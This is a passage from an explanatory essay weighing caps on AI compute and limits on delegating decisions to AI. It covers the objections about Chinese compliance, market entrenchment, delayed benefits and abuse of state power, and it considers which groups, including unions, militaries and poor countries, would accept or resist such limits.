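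These people might not support a cap. The AP-NORC question was about speed and did not mention higher prices for AI services or a possible Chinese lead. Many voters also have more local concerns. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and Texas paused approvals of data centre connections to its grid in 2026 because of pressure on electricity supply. Such limits may slow construction, but companies can often build in the next county or state.

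### The case against a cap, and the replies

Critics mainly doubt that China would comply. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, argues that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A cap based on present holdings would require China to stop trying, while one based on population would require the United States to give up its lead. China might sign either one and cheat, since a secret advantage would be worth most while the cap held its rival back.

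Supporters reply that arms control treaties don't depend on trust. Inspectors would count the chips, and either country could resume building if it found a serious breach. Supporters also say that China's leaders have their own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls. This is a reasonable defence of a cap on the total, which could tolerate a few per cent of hidden chips, but it is much less convincing for a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, because forty hidden chips could complete one in a year.

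A cap could also entrench the largest companies. Allowances based on past use would go mostly to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. A newcomer would have to buy allowances from the companies it hoped to compete with, and they could refuse to sell. Supporters suggest auctions, a reserve for newcomers, and limits on how much one company may hold, like those Iceland sets for fishing quotas. Auctions alone would not solve the problem, since the richest companies could outbid everyone else.

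A cap could also delay the benefits of AI. If it delayed by one year a treatment that saves 100,000 lives annually, 100,000 people would die who could have been saved. Supporters can answer that a one in 80,000 chance of human extinction also amounts to about 100,000 expected deaths, so even a tiny reduction in that risk would justify the delay. The arithmetic is right, but nobody can show that a cap would reduce the risk by even that much, and similar reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice. The reply is more persuasive to people who already think the risk is several per cent.

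The objection about state power is harder to answer. Officials who allocate compute could favour their friends over their critics, and inspectors who see what runs on the chips could steal trade secrets or watch dissidents. A cap meant to protect people's influence could then concentrate it in a few officials. Decisions about chip exports already attract pressure. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

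Supporters would limit inspections to large data centres, publish every allocation and let companies appeal to courts. They also point out that without a cap, a few companies may gain as much power with less oversight. The safeguards could work in countries with independent courts but would offer little protection in China, where the government could use a treaty as cover for controls it wanted anyway. If efficiency gains later forced inspectors to check much smaller computers, the risk of abuse would grow everywhere.

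### Who would accept limits on delegated decisions

Countries could all adopt the same percentage limit on delegated decisions, or each set its own, without having to divide a total among themselves. A country would also get much of the benefit even if it acted alone, since its own courts and hospitals would keep people who can work without AI. In that respect, these limits are more like the early American cuts to CFCs than a compute cap is.

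Unions are likely to support a cap, because a minimum human share protects jobs as well as human judgement. Professional bodies for doctors or lawyers would have similar reasons. People who fear that a machine will refuse them a loan without anyone reading their application would also have reason to support one.

Employers and software companies would resist a cap, especially where foreign rivals face no limit. Resistance also seems to grow with the number of decisions covered. California's governor, for example, signed the law on dismissals only after vetoing a much broader version. Public agencies with long backlogs might also object, as might applicants who would rather get a quick answer from a machine than wait months for an official.

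Generals worry that an enemy's AI will act faster than their own officers can. Even so, the United States and China have found it easier to agree on human involvement in military decisions than on compute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This promise commits the two countries to little, because being "involved" could mean approving a plan that an AI wrote. Bessent also described no way to check that either side keeps it.

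Poor countries might have the best reason to object to a uniform percentage cap. A region that needs 100,000 diagnoses a year might have enough doctors for only 20,000. If AI could make at most 40% of diagnoses, the doctors' 20,000 would have to be at least 60% of the total, so AI could add only about 13,000, and about 67,000 patients would go undiagnosed. A rich region with enough doctors for everyone could meet the same cap without turning anyone away.
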